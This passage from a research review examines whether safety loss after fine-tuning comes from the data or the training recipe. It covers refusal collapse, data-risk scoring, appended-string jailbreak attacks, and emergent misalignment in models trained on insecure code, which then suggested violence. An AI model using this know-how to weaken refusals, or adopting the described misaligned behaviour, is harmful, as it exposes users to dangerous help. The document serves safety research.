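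The 2023 study found that the number of passes made little difference to the attack success rate (ASR). Kim and colleagues saw the same at a learning rate of 0.00005, where the ASR rose early and stayed high. At a lower learning rate, they report that the ASR fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, with a utility score of about 3.9.

### What equal utility leaves open

The damage to refusals counts as an optimizer artifact only if the model trained with tuned settings learned as much from Dolly as the model that lost its refusals. MT-Bench is a poor test of this because Llama-2-7B-Chat could already answer general questions before fine-tuning, so similar utility shows only that the two models are about equally good assistants. Comparing them at matched loss on held-out Dolly examples would settle the question.

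The obedience examples illustrate the problem. There are only ten, and they resemble those in the warmup experiment. Tuning reduced the resulting attack success rate from 45.77% to zero. The utility score was 3.03 both times, but it doesn't show whether the tuned model had learned to be obedient.

The paper also gives two inconsistent utility scores, 3.88 and 4.46, for a standard Dolly run with an ASR of 15.96%. The tuned model beats both, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion, but it makes the size of the difference uncertain.

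Tuning the training settings may also have made the models more reluctant in general. On complex but harmless prompts, Llama 2's score fell from 80.5% with standard settings to 74.8% with tuned ones, and Qwen and Phi-3 lost 8.6 and 5.2 points. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, Llama 2's share of toxic answers rose slightly, from 5.7% to 6.4%. Part of the improvement on openly harmful requests may therefore come from the models refusing more requests of all kinds.

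### Averaging the weights

Searching for good settings takes many training runs, so Kim and colleagues propose a method that works with the standard ones. It keeps an exponential moving average of the weights, starting from those of the original model:

```
average = eta * average + (1 - eta) * current
```

The method brought the ASR to about 3% on both Dolly and Alpaca. Llama 2 scored 80.0% on the harmless prompts, almost as high as after standard fine-tuning. The paper gives eta as 0.1 in its settings but as 0.25 in a separate test with the same 2.70% result. In that test, raising eta to 0.4 eliminated harmful answers but lowered utility to 3.29. Averaging every five steps instead of every step left the ASR at 12.12%.

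The formula would do little to keep the model close to its original weights, which is its purpose. With eta at 0.25, the original weights' share of the average after ten steps is 0.25 to the power of 10, or about one in a million, and the average consists almost entirely of the last few updates. If each update instead started from the averaged weights, a step of size s would move the average by 0.75 × s, which is equivalent to lowering the learning rate by a quarter. Such a small reduction seems unlikely to remove most of the damage.

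Mixing in the original weights at every step would explain the result better, because it would keep pulling the model back toward where it started. The researchers may have done this. In a separate test, they also mixed the original and fine-tuned weights and found that this let them control the attack success rate.

### A harmless dataset that did no damage

Kim and colleagues also found a data effect. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on ORCA, a dataset in which GPT-4 explains its answers in detail, using samples about the same size as Dolly and Alpaca.

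| Dataset | Examples | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 14,400 | 15.96% | 3.88 |
| ORCA | 15,000 | 0.0% | 4.83 |
| Alpaca | 49,800 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| ORCA | 50,000 | 0.19% | 5.04 |

An ASR of 0.19% is one request out of 520. In comparisons of equal size, the choice of dataset changed the result by 16 and 18 points, more than tuning the training settings did on either Dolly or Alpaca.

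The training settings were probably equal, though the paper doesn't fully establish this. It lists one default learning rate and batch size, and the datasets are matched in size, so a pass through each takes about the same number of updates. But the experiments used between one and ten passes, and the paper doesn't give the number for this comparison.

The method of counting harmful answers may have favoured ORCA. The list of refusal phrases includes single words such as "illegal" and "unethical", and a model trained on long explanations has more chances to use one of them while still giving harmful help. ORCA might also contain some refusals. Kim and colleagues don't mention removing them, and even a few could matter. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on ten safety examples brought the ASR back to zero after 100 harmless examples had damaged a model. If refusals in ORCA caused the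 difference, it would still be a data effect, but weak evidence about ordinary instructions.

The researchers considered whether ORCA did no damage because it resembles safety training data more closely than Dolly or Alpaca does. On a scale from 0 to 1, its similarity to an open safety dataset was 0.013, compared with 0.002 for Dolly and 0.005 for Alpaca. The ranking is consistent with this explanation, but they consider all three values too low for similarity alone to explain the result.

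Nobody reports ORCA's ASR with the tuned settings. If it stayed at zero, as seems likely, the interaction between dataset and recipe would be

0 − 0 − 4.62 + 15.96 = 11.34 percentage points

This equals the whole benefit of better settings on Dolly, because training on ORCA caused no damage for them to remove. Most of the loss on Dolly would then have required both that dataset and the standard settings.

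### Scoring individual examples

Examples within one dataset may differ as much as whole datasets do. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) removed openly harmful examples and those that taught refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, then scored each remaining example for how likely it was to weaken refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on either 100 high-scoring examples or 100 random ones, with five seeds for each. Every run used five epochs and a learning rate of 0.00005.

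Fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 13.0%, while high-scoring examples gave 71.0% or 66.5%, depending on the scoring method. Both exceed the 65.8% from 100 openly harmful examples. On Dolly, the more effective scoring method raised the ASR from 8.2% to 53.3%. Each comparison used the same recipe and number of examples, so the results are strong evidence of a data effect at that recipe.

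Newer studies scored more examples. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 1,000 high-scoring, low-scoring or random examples. They used LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0001, with warmup over the first tenth of training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* divided examples into five groups of 1,000, from the riskiest to the least risky, and trained on each with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00005. The table gives one result from each study and one from *When Safety Routing Breaks*, which used full fine-tuning. The safety tests and judges differ between studies, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

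| Study | Model and data | Learning rate | Random | Highest risk | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 100 from Alpaca | 0.00005 | 13.0% | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 from Dolly | 0.00005 | – | 71.3% | 2.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 1,000 from Dolly | 0.0001 | 20.0% | 86.5% | 0.0% |
| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Llama 3.1 8B, 100 from Alpaca | 0.00005 | 76.2% | – | 52.7% |

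The Llama 3 result shows that warmup doesn't protect refusals from every harmless dataset. It also shows that harmless data can make a model safer, since Llama 3's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 3.5% to 0.0% after training on the low-scoring examples.

### Removing the riskiest examples

Developers usually fine-tune on a whole dataset, so the more practical test is to remove the high-scoring examples and train on the rest. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3 and removed the riskiest fifth. As a control, they removed a random fifth instead. They trained each model with three seeds and tested it with an automated attack that adds a string of characters to each harmful request to get around the model's refusals.

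| Model | All examples | Random fifth removed | Riskiest fifth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is the relative fall in Qwen's ASR, from 47.7% to 37.0%, or 10.7 percentage points. Removing more data did not always help, as the smaller Llama's ASR went back up to 39.0% when 40% of the data was removed. These results concern a mixed dataset, not a purely harmless one, because Tülu 3 includes refusals of harmful requests. A larger cut may remove more of these refusals, which protect the model.

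Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on 10,000 examples from Dolly. On a benchmark of direct harmful requests, Llama 3's attack success rate rose from 12.8% to 79.0% after training on all the examples, and to 60.0% after training without the riskiest fifth. Removing that fifth therefore left 47 points of the 66-point increase. Milder examples may have caused the remaining increase, or the training settings may have weakened refusals with almost any data. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing more than one set of training settings.

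*When Safety Routing Breaks* concludes that the choice of examples affects how badly refusals break, but not whether they break. Fine-tuning on even 100 examples ranked among the least risky raised the attack success rate above 50%. The examples that a second scoring method ranked safest sometimes did more damage than random ones.

However, the same paper shows that this depends heavily on the training method. Llama 3.1 had an ASR of 6.2% before training. Fine-tuning all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples raised this to 75.4%, while LoRA lowered it to 2.4%. Full fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. The content of 100 everyday instructions seems very unlikely to have caused such a large drop, especially since LoRA left the score at 68.2%.

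LoRA may have learned less in the roughly 20 updates that this dataset allows. After training on 5,000 examples, its attack success rate was 44.8%, compared with 71.2% for full fine-tuning. The learning rates were 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00005 for full fine-tuning, but equal rates wouldn't have made the comparison fair, because the two methods train different parameters.

### Whether the ranking survives another recipe

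Most of these studies rank examples under one training recipe, and the ranking could change under another. A score calculated before training is most accurate for the first few updates. Once a long run has moved the weights, the same example may push them in a different direction. Adam also rescales every gradient, so examples with similar raw gradients can have different effects.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tests several learning rates with Qwen3-8B on Dolly. The order of the five groups stayed the same at every rate, but the differences between them shrank greatly:

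| Learning rate | Riskiest group | Least risky group | Data effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 71.3% | 2.6% | 68.7 points |
| 0.00001 | 13.9% | between 0% and 13.9% | at most 13.9 points |

Lowering the learning rate removed 57.4 points from the riskiest group and could remove at most 2.6 from the least risky one, so the interaction between the examples and the learning rate is at least 54.8 points. This is the clearest evidence in the dispute because it varies both the data and the training settings. But the models trained at the lower rate made the same number of passes through the data, so they probably learned less. The results don't show how much of the damage would return if they were trained until the losses were equal.

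The ranking also held when the researchers switched from LoRA to full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.000005. The result was 10.7% for the riskiest group and 2.6% for the least risky. Scores from Qwen3-8B also ranked examples correctly for the versions with 14 and 32 billion weights.

Other rankings have been less reliable outside their original setting. The paper applied one of He and colleagues' scoring methods to the model and dataset they had used, Llama 2 and Alpaca. After ten passes of LoRA training on 1,000 examples, the riskiest group had an ASR of 14.0% and the least risky 6.5%, compared with 66.5% and 3.8% in the original experiment. The new training settings could break refusals, since examples chosen by the paper's own scores gave an ASR of 53.3%. The groups were also ten times larger than in the original experiment, which may have diluted the most damaging examples, and the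 judge was different. When Reddy and colleagues used the same method to remove a fifth of Tülu 3, the ASR of their three small models stayed within 3 points of the full-dataset result.

Reddy and colleagues tried three learning rates and chose 0.0001, but report safety results only for that one. Repeating the comparison between the riskiest fifth of the data and a random fifth at the other two rates, with checkpoints matched on held-out loss, would show whether the benefit depends on the learning rate.

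### The safety basin

In 2024, ShengYun Peng and colleagues added random changes of increasing size to the weights of chat models. Refusals survived small changes almost intact, then collapsed abruptly as the changes grew. The researchers called the region of weights where refusals survive the "safety basin", an idea that suggests how the data and the settings could both matter.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added random noise to every weight. As they increased the noise, utility declined only slowly, but refusals had disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004. Around the original weights, the loss rose more steeply for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Among their fine-tuned models, those whose weights had moved further tended to have a higher attack success rate.

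Fine-tuning can produce a similar collapse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* follows Qwen3-8B as it trains on 5,000 Dolly examples at a learning rate of 0.000005. The researchers trained a separate copy on harmful answers and used the change in its weights as a reference direction. They then measured how far the Dolly run moved in that direction and used another model to rate the safety of the Dolly-trained model's answers.

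Early in the run, the model moved 6 units in the harmful direction, but its safety rating fell only from about 5 to 4. Later it moved more slowly, yet the rating dropped below 1. A small further movement could have had this effect if the model had reached the edge of its safety basin. But Llama 3.1's rating declined more evenly during training on Alpaca, so the edge may be gradual for some combinations of model and data.

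Movement in the harmful direction doesn't prove that Dolly contains harmful content. Both runs trained the model to answer instructions in a new style, so part of the direction they share may come from fine-tuning in general.

### Direction and distance

The basin is unlikely to have the same width in every direction. The change that fine-tuning makes to the weights has a direction and a length:

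fine-tuned weights = original weights + length × direction

As a first approximation, the data determine the direction and the recipe determines the length. Suppose refusals fail after the weights move 3 units in Dolly's direction or 10 units in ORCA's. The results would then look like this:

| Distance moved | Dolly | ORCA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | Refusals survive | Refusals survive |
| 5 units | Refusals fail | Refusals survive |
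| 12 units | Refusals fail | Refusals fail |

A researcher who compares the datasets at 5 units will blame Dolly, and one who trains on Dolly at both 2 and 5 units will blame the training settings, but both would be describing the same basin. This explanation fits the results for ORCA and the tuned settings. It also fits the results for the five groups of Dolly examples, where lowering the learning rate helped the riskiest group most but didn't change the order of the groups.

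The approximation has limits because more data usually means more updates, so the dataset also affects the length. In one comparison in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, increasing the number of Alpaca examples from 3,000 to 50,000 increased the weights' movement in the harmful direction from about 8 to 12 units.

Training settings can also affect the direction in which the weights move. LoRA, for example, restricts the possible directions. The distance the weights move can hardly explain on its own why warmup protected refusals on SamSum, since warmup barely reduced the total amount of training. Joshi and colleagues also found that the size of the weight changes did not clearly identify the runs with the worst forgetting.

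### A random change of the same length

The basin suggests a control experiment for fine-tuning. A researcher can measure how far fine-tuning moved the weights, then move the original weights the same distance in a random direction. This random change contains nothing learned from the data, so if it removes as many refusals as fine-tuning did, the distance alone is enough to explain the loss.

For a change d in the weights, the length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The control model is then

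```
control = original + random * length(d) / length(random)
```

The random weight change should match the size of the fine-tuning change in each weight matrix separately, because some layers may matter more for refusals and fine-tuning rarely changes all layers equally. For a LoRA run, the random change should also have the same rank as the real one. Repeating the test with several random draws would show how much the result depends on chance.

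The noise test by Kim and colleagues comes closest to this control, but they don't say how long the noise was relative to a fine-tuning update. It is unclear whether anyone else has run the test with noise and update matched in length.

A rough calculation shows why matching is necessary. One pass through Dolly takes about 900 updates, each of which moves a weight by up to roughly 0.00002. If every update moved it the same way, the weight would end 0.018 from where it started. If the updates changed sign at random, the typical distance would be

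0.00002 × √900 = 0.0006

Refusals had disappeared at a noise level of 0.004, between these two figures. Without measuring the actual update, a researcher can't tell whether a random change of equal length would stay well inside the basin or go far beyond its edge.

The random change will probably do less damage than the real one. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random change typically has only about 1/84,000 of its length in any one chosen direction. If refusals depend mainly on a few directions, a random change barely affects them unless it is very large. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that the sharpest direction in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the sharpness measured for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions.

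A random change that leaves refusals intact would therefore rule out distance alone as the cause, but it wouldn't show that Dolly's content was the cause. Fine-tuning on any dataset might move the weights in a more damaging direction than a random change would. A better comparison is with another dataset that taught the model just as much. The researcher could scale ORCA's weight change to the length of Dolly's. If ORCA moved the weights by 4 units and Dolly by 5, the researcher would multiply every entry of ORCA's change by 1.25. If refusals still survived, the direction set by the data would matter. Shrinking Dolly's change would show at what distance refusals return. Neither test requires further training.

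*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* contains part of this experiment. The researchers moved three models by increasing amounts in the harmful direction, and the safety ratings fell steadily. When they moved the models in a direction taken from safety training instead, the ratings rose for two of the three. Direction therefore matters for training data chosen to be harmful or safe. The researchers did not try the same scaling with the changes produced by harmless datasets or with a random direction.

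Because noise can make a model incoherent, the researcher also has to check that the control model still responds sensibly to ordinary questions.

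## Emergent misalignment: changing the dataset and changing the schedule

Emergent misalignment starts with data that are harmful within one narrow task, unlike the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning. For example, GPT-4o trained on insecure code suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Some researchers have studied this shift by changing only the dataset, and others by changing only the learning-rate schedule.

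### Insecure code and its two controls

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded gibberish.

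They also trained models on two control datasets, which *Conditional misalignment* describes in detail:

| Dataset | Request | Answer | Misaligned answers (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding task | Flawed code | About 20% |
| Secure | The same coding task | Safe code | Close to 0% |
| Educational | Asks for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same flawed code | Close to 0% |

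The size of the effect varies widely between models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites rates of roughly 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect also depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because they gave interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance, compared with 20% on those eight. The choice of questions affects how common the behaviour seems, but it can't explain the gap between the datasets, because every model was tested on the same questions.

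This comparison is strong evidence for a data effect. The learning rate, the warmup, the reset of Adam's averages and the number of updates were the same for all three datasets. If any of these had been enough to misalign GPT-4o regardless of the data, the control models would have been misaligned too. The comparison used only one training recipe, however, so the result might differ with another.

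The secure control pairs the same requests with secure code, so training on code alone isn't the cause. The insecure code alone isn't the cause either, because the educational control keeps it and changes only the reason for writing it. Fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the answers, so models trained on the insecure and educational datasets learn to produce exactly the same text in different contexts. Betley and colleagues suggest that a teacher's request gives the flaws an innocent explanation, whereas unrequested flaws fit an assistant with bad intentions.

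The educational control is useful only if the model learns about as much from it as from the insecure data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on either dataset write insecure code at about the same rate. The comparison therefore holds learning roughly equal, much as a loss-matched comparison does.

However, the educational data are not harmless for every model. *Conditional misalignment* repeated the training on GPT-4.1 with seven seeds. On the standard questions, the educational models gave almost no misaligned answers. When the researchers wrapped each question in a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. (For GPT-4o, the educational rate was only 0.3%.)

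### A hidden difference between matched datasets

Two datasets with the same questions can still differ in ways the researcher didn't intend. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The safe answers seemed to remove the misalignment within 40 examples, and the model stayed aligned even through the second round of risky advice.

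The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the risky advice could misalign the model again, and most of the apparent rapid cure disappeared. Much of the data effect in their original comparison therefore came from the length of the answers, not their safety. Longer answers also contain more tokens, so the model gets more training in the same number of steps. A matched pair should have answers of similar length and format, as well as the same questions.

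### Where the misalignment spreads

Once researchers know that a dataset causes misalignment, they can vary one of its properties at a time. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built twelve datasets by combining three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Every prompt has a harmful answer and a safe one. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the harmful answers in each dataset and tested each copy on all twelve datasets.

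Misalignment spread more easily to another domain than to another task. A model trained on harmful tutoring in medicine was also likely to tutor harmfully in finance, but less likely to write a harmful critique. Advice and tutoring were an exception and affected each other strongly, possibly because both let a model tell the user what to do.

This matters for attribution because most tests of emergent misalignment use only a few kinds of question. A test made up of requests for advice would make a harmful advice dataset look worse than a harmful summarization dataset, even if each did equal damage within its own task. Rates of misalignment were also higher on prompts that left more room for a harmful but coherent answer. An open question about a risky investment, for example, leaves more room than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics.

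Askin and colleagues repeated the experiment in an artificial language, where each task has two valid answers and neither is harmful. They trained a small model to give the first kind of answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the second kind in one cell. The change again spread more across domains than across tasks, so the pattern doesn't depend on harmful content.

### Changing the text while the teacher stays fixed

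In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the text it reads. Distillation can separate the input from the training target. A student model can read text from any source while learning to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token.

Askin and colleagues used this to vary the text and the teacher independently. They misaligned one copy of Qwen3-14B on medical tutoring and another on sports summaries. Each copy served as the teacher twice, once with text written by the medical model and once with text written by the sports model. Both models wrote their text in response to the same prompts. The table shows the student's average misalignment on four kinds of question.

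| Teacher | Text from the medical model | Text from the sports model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | 12.8% | 16.4% |

Swapping the teacher changed the rate by 40.0 points on the medical model's text and by 35.3 points on the sports model's, while swapping the text changed it by at most 3.6 points. The student's pattern of misalignment across the four kinds of question also followed the teacher.

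Changing the text had a much larger effect when the new text came from a different subject. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student, distillation on a broad set of everyday prompts produced 71.5% misaligned answers on average. Distillation on mathematics problems produced about 30%, despite using more than six times as many examples. The original model's rate was 6.7%, and it rose to 21.8% even when the text consisted of correct reference solutions. Those solutions contained nothing harmful, so the student must have learned the harmful behaviour from the teacher's probabilities.

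A study that uses distillation should treat the teacher as a separate factor, alongside the dataset and the optimizer. Defining the recipe as everything except the data would make the teacher in these experiments part of the recipe, but the result isn't an optimizer artifact, because the teacher supplies much of what the student learns.

### Twenty-nine learning-rate schedules

The opposite experiment keeps the harmful data and changes the training schedule. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for a schedule that would let a model learn a harmful dataset without becoming broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice, using 29 schedules from two families.

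The cosine schedules lower the learning rate along a smooth curve, and some of them restart it at the peak and lower it again. They had 5, 30 or 80 steps of warmup in runs of about 300 steps. The cyclic schedules move the rate up and down repeatedly between two limits, in three forms:

| Cyclic form | How the peaks change |
|---|---|
| Triangular | Every peak is equally high |
| Triangular2 | Each rise is half as large as the one before |
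| Exponential range | The rises shrink gradually at every step |

These schedules might have led to different solutions. A high learning rate midway through training can push a model out of one minimum of the loss, as restarts in continued pre-training seem to do. The model might then settle in another minimum where it behaves better.

To look for such a case, Zhang and colleagues defined the Max Score Difference:

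```
largest value of (score of A - score of B)
over all pairs of runs where loss of A < loss of B
```

The score measures alignment or harmlessness from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Suppose run A ends with a loss of 0.80 and a score of 40, and run B with a loss of 0.85 and a score of 30. Run A fits the harmful data better but still scores 10 points higher, so this pair contributes 10. If misalignment always rose as loss fell, any contribution would come from noise.

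Noise is a serious problem for this measure, because 29 runs form 406 pairs and the formula picks the most extreme one. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated it with different numbers of test questions:

| Test | Questions | Largest difference in alignment | Largest difference in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Harmfulness questions | 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
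| Harmfulness questions | 100 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Harmfulness questions | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| General user questions | 100 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

With 24 questions, one schedule seems to beat another by up to 19 points, but most of this advantage disappears with more questions. If it were only sampling noise, it should shrink roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so an advantage of 14.4 points at 24 questions should fall to about 3.9 at 320. It actually falls to 1.5, which leaves no sign of a real advantage. The models averaged only 18 out of 100 for alignment on these questions, so a better schedule had plenty of room to score higher.

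Training loss predicted the outcome much better than the type of schedule did. On the 320 harmfulness questions, the correlation between loss and alignment was 0.84, and lower loss went with worse alignment. On the 200 general questions the correlation was 0.51, so loss accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between runs. In most of the other combinations of model and data tested, misalignment also grew as the loss fell, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the loss.

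### What the schedules did not vary

This is good evidence that the shape of the schedule matters little for this model and dataset. It is weaker evidence about the recipe as a whole, because many of the schedules ended up close together, and cyclic runs with the same learning rate had very similar loss curves throughout. The comparisons of forgetting at equal loss, in which higher learning rates caused more forgetting, covered a wider range of rates.

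Every schedule also included at least five warmup steps, so the 29 didn't include the change from no warmup to ten steps that protected Llama 2's refusals when it trained on dialogue summaries. That change probably wouldn't have helped here, because it made no difference when Llama 2 trained on openly harmful examples.

Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate sometimes had very different profiles, so two schedules with equal average scores might also produce different kinds of harmful answer.

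The most important limitations are the single model, the single dataset and the use of LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt show why LoRA matters by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with both LoRA and full fine-tuning on harmful and harmless versions of a code dataset and a medical dataset. The code results pool four seeds, and the medical results come from one.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
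| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The data effect of insecure code is 3.3 percentage points with LoRA and 0.2 with full fine-tuning. For medical advice, it is 24.9 points with LoRA and 21.1 with full fine-tuning. The interactions between data and method are similar in percentage points, at about 3.2 for code and 3.7 for medical advice, but switching to full fine-tuning removes about 95% of the code's data effect and only 15% of the medical advice's. A researcher who studied only one of these datasets might therefore conclude that the method decides everything or that it hardly matters, depending on the dataset.

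LoRA and full fine-tuning also used different learning rates, but this doesn't explain the result for code. LoRA still gave 3.5% misaligned answers when run with the same training software and learning rate as full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning ended at a higher training loss than LoRA, so Drake and Eberstadt also ran it at a lower learning rate, which matched the losses. In that run, only 6 of 800 answers were misaligned, compared with 2 of 800 after training on secure code.

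By this test, the misalignment from insecure code is an optimizer artifact in this model. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because most answers in the loss-matched run were code, and the scoring can count only prose answers as misaligned. The LoRA result also varied between seeds, and the misalignment didn't appear at all in one of the five.

They also found the pattern that Zhang and colleagues had looked for without success. As they raised the LoRA rank from 1 to 64, misalignment fell from 10.4% to 1.3%, even though the rank-64 model reached a lower training loss. Lower loss therefore doesn't always mean more misalignment when something other than the schedule changes. The experiment used one seed per rank, and models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed little misalignment at any rank.

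### Equal loss or equal task score

Schreiber and Goldstein reach almost the opposite conclusion from Zhang and colleagues. They describe emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of training for too long. For each model, they compared checkpoints trained on insecure code with matching checkpoints trained on secure code, and looked for the last pair that did not differ significantly in alignment.

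DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that point at step 8 of 40 with both seeds. With one seed, it had by then learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. The average across the seven runs that showed the effect was also 93%, with a range from 75% to 100%. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints were unavailable, reducing the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

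The two studies disagree mainly because they measure learning differently. A model may write insecure code nearly every time and still lower its loss by becoming more confident in each token. If it gives each token of the flawed code a probability of 0.6 at one checkpoint and 0.9 at a later one, its behaviour on the task may look much the same, but the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11. The later checkpoint can be more misaligned even though its task score is almost the same.

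Whether the misalignment counts as an optimizer artifact therefore depends on whether the runs are matched on loss or on task score. Developers fine-tune to improve the task score, and by that measure much of the misalignment was avoidable. Testing whether the schedule does anything beyond controlling how closely the model fits the data requires matching the runs on loss, and Zhang and colleagues found no such effect.

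The safe checkpoints may also be less safe than they look. Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the models were equally aligned, particularly with only 720 answers for each. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much like its secure-code control, but the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully misaligned model.

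### The baseline cost of fine-tuning

Most datasets for studying emergent misalignment consist of text generated by other language models, and this text can carry hidden traits of the model that generated it. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues collected human answers to chemistry questions from StackOverflow, where users vote on each other's answers. They made two datasets from the same questions, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted.

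Both datasets caused some broad misalignment, but the worst-rated answers caused more. That difference is a data effect. The misalignment from the best-rated answers is harder to explain, since most of those answers are presumably correct and helpful. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports misalignment after training on aligned data, so the effect may not be specific to chemistry questions.

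With the recipe fixed, the total shift from the worst-rated answers has only two parts:

total shift = (best-rated − untrained) + (worst-rated − best-rated)

The first bracket is the baseline cost, meaning the change that happens even with good answers.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* gives the figures needed to measure both parts on four other datasets. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful answers and on harmless ones from the same domain. Before this training, 0.08% of the model's answers were misaligned.

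| Data | After harmless answers | After harmful answers | Baseline cost | Data effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.34% | 4.01% | 1.26 points | 2.67 points |
| Legal advice | 0.33% | 25.29% | 0.25 points | 24.96 points |
| Medical advice | 0.00% | 19.75% | −0.08 points | 19.75 points |
| Security advice | 0.12% | 26.25% | 0.04 points | 26.13 points |

For the three kinds of advice, almost all of the shift is a data effect. For code, about a third is a baseline effect. Training on secure code also raised the share of incoherent answers from 1.1% to 10.7%, so some of the baseline effect may be damage to the model's general ability that the judge misclassified as bad intentions. Each figure comes from one run, and the learning rate of 0.0001 was ten times what Drake and Eberstadt used for LoRA, which may have increased the baseline effect.

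The harmless answers in these datasets came from language models, so they were probably closer to Qwen's own style than human answers on StackOverflow are. An unfamiliar style might partly explain why even the best-rated chemistry answers did harm. Fraser and colleagues similarly found that human-written answers did more damage than a model's own.

A third dataset, made of the original model's own answers to the same chemistry questions, would test this. The researcher would fine-tune the original model on those answers with the same recipe. If this run caused as much misalignment as the best-rated human answers, the cause would be further training itself. If it caused none, the cause would be something about the human answers, such as their style, errors or tone. But a model already predicts its own answers well, so this run would start with small gradients and change the model little. The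 researcher should therefore also include answers that another well-behaved model rewrote in the style of the StackOverflow posts, which would keep the style unfamiliar and remove the errors.

Lost coherence could also account for part of the shift, since Zhang and colleagues note that it affects their alignment score.

### Why training prefers general misalignment

A model can fit a dataset of bad medical advice by giving bad advice only on medicine, or by giving bad advice on everything, including money and history. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (ICLR 2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why training so often leads to the second, more general solution.

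They first had to produce the narrow one. They did this by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model's answers in other domains moved away from those of the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities p of one model with the probabilities q of another:

KL = sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens

The KL divergence is zero if the models agree exactly. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.51. With a penalty on this divergence, the model learned to give bad medical advice while behaving normally elsewhere, so training can reach the narrow solution.

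Soligo and colleagues then found that the general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. It reached a lower loss on the medical data with a smaller change to the weights, and its loss rose less when they added random noise to that change. When they removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data, the narrow solution turned back into the general one.

It may seem odd that a model which misbehaves everywhere fits medical examples better than one trained to misbehave only there. One possible reason is that the narrow model has to recognise each question as medical, and the loss punishes rare mistakes severely. Suppose the general model gives every harmful answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. The narrow model gives 0.95 on 99 questions out of 100 but fails to recognise the last one as medical and gives the harmful answer only 0.0001. Its average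 loss is

0.99 × 0.051 + 0.01 × 9.21 = 0.14

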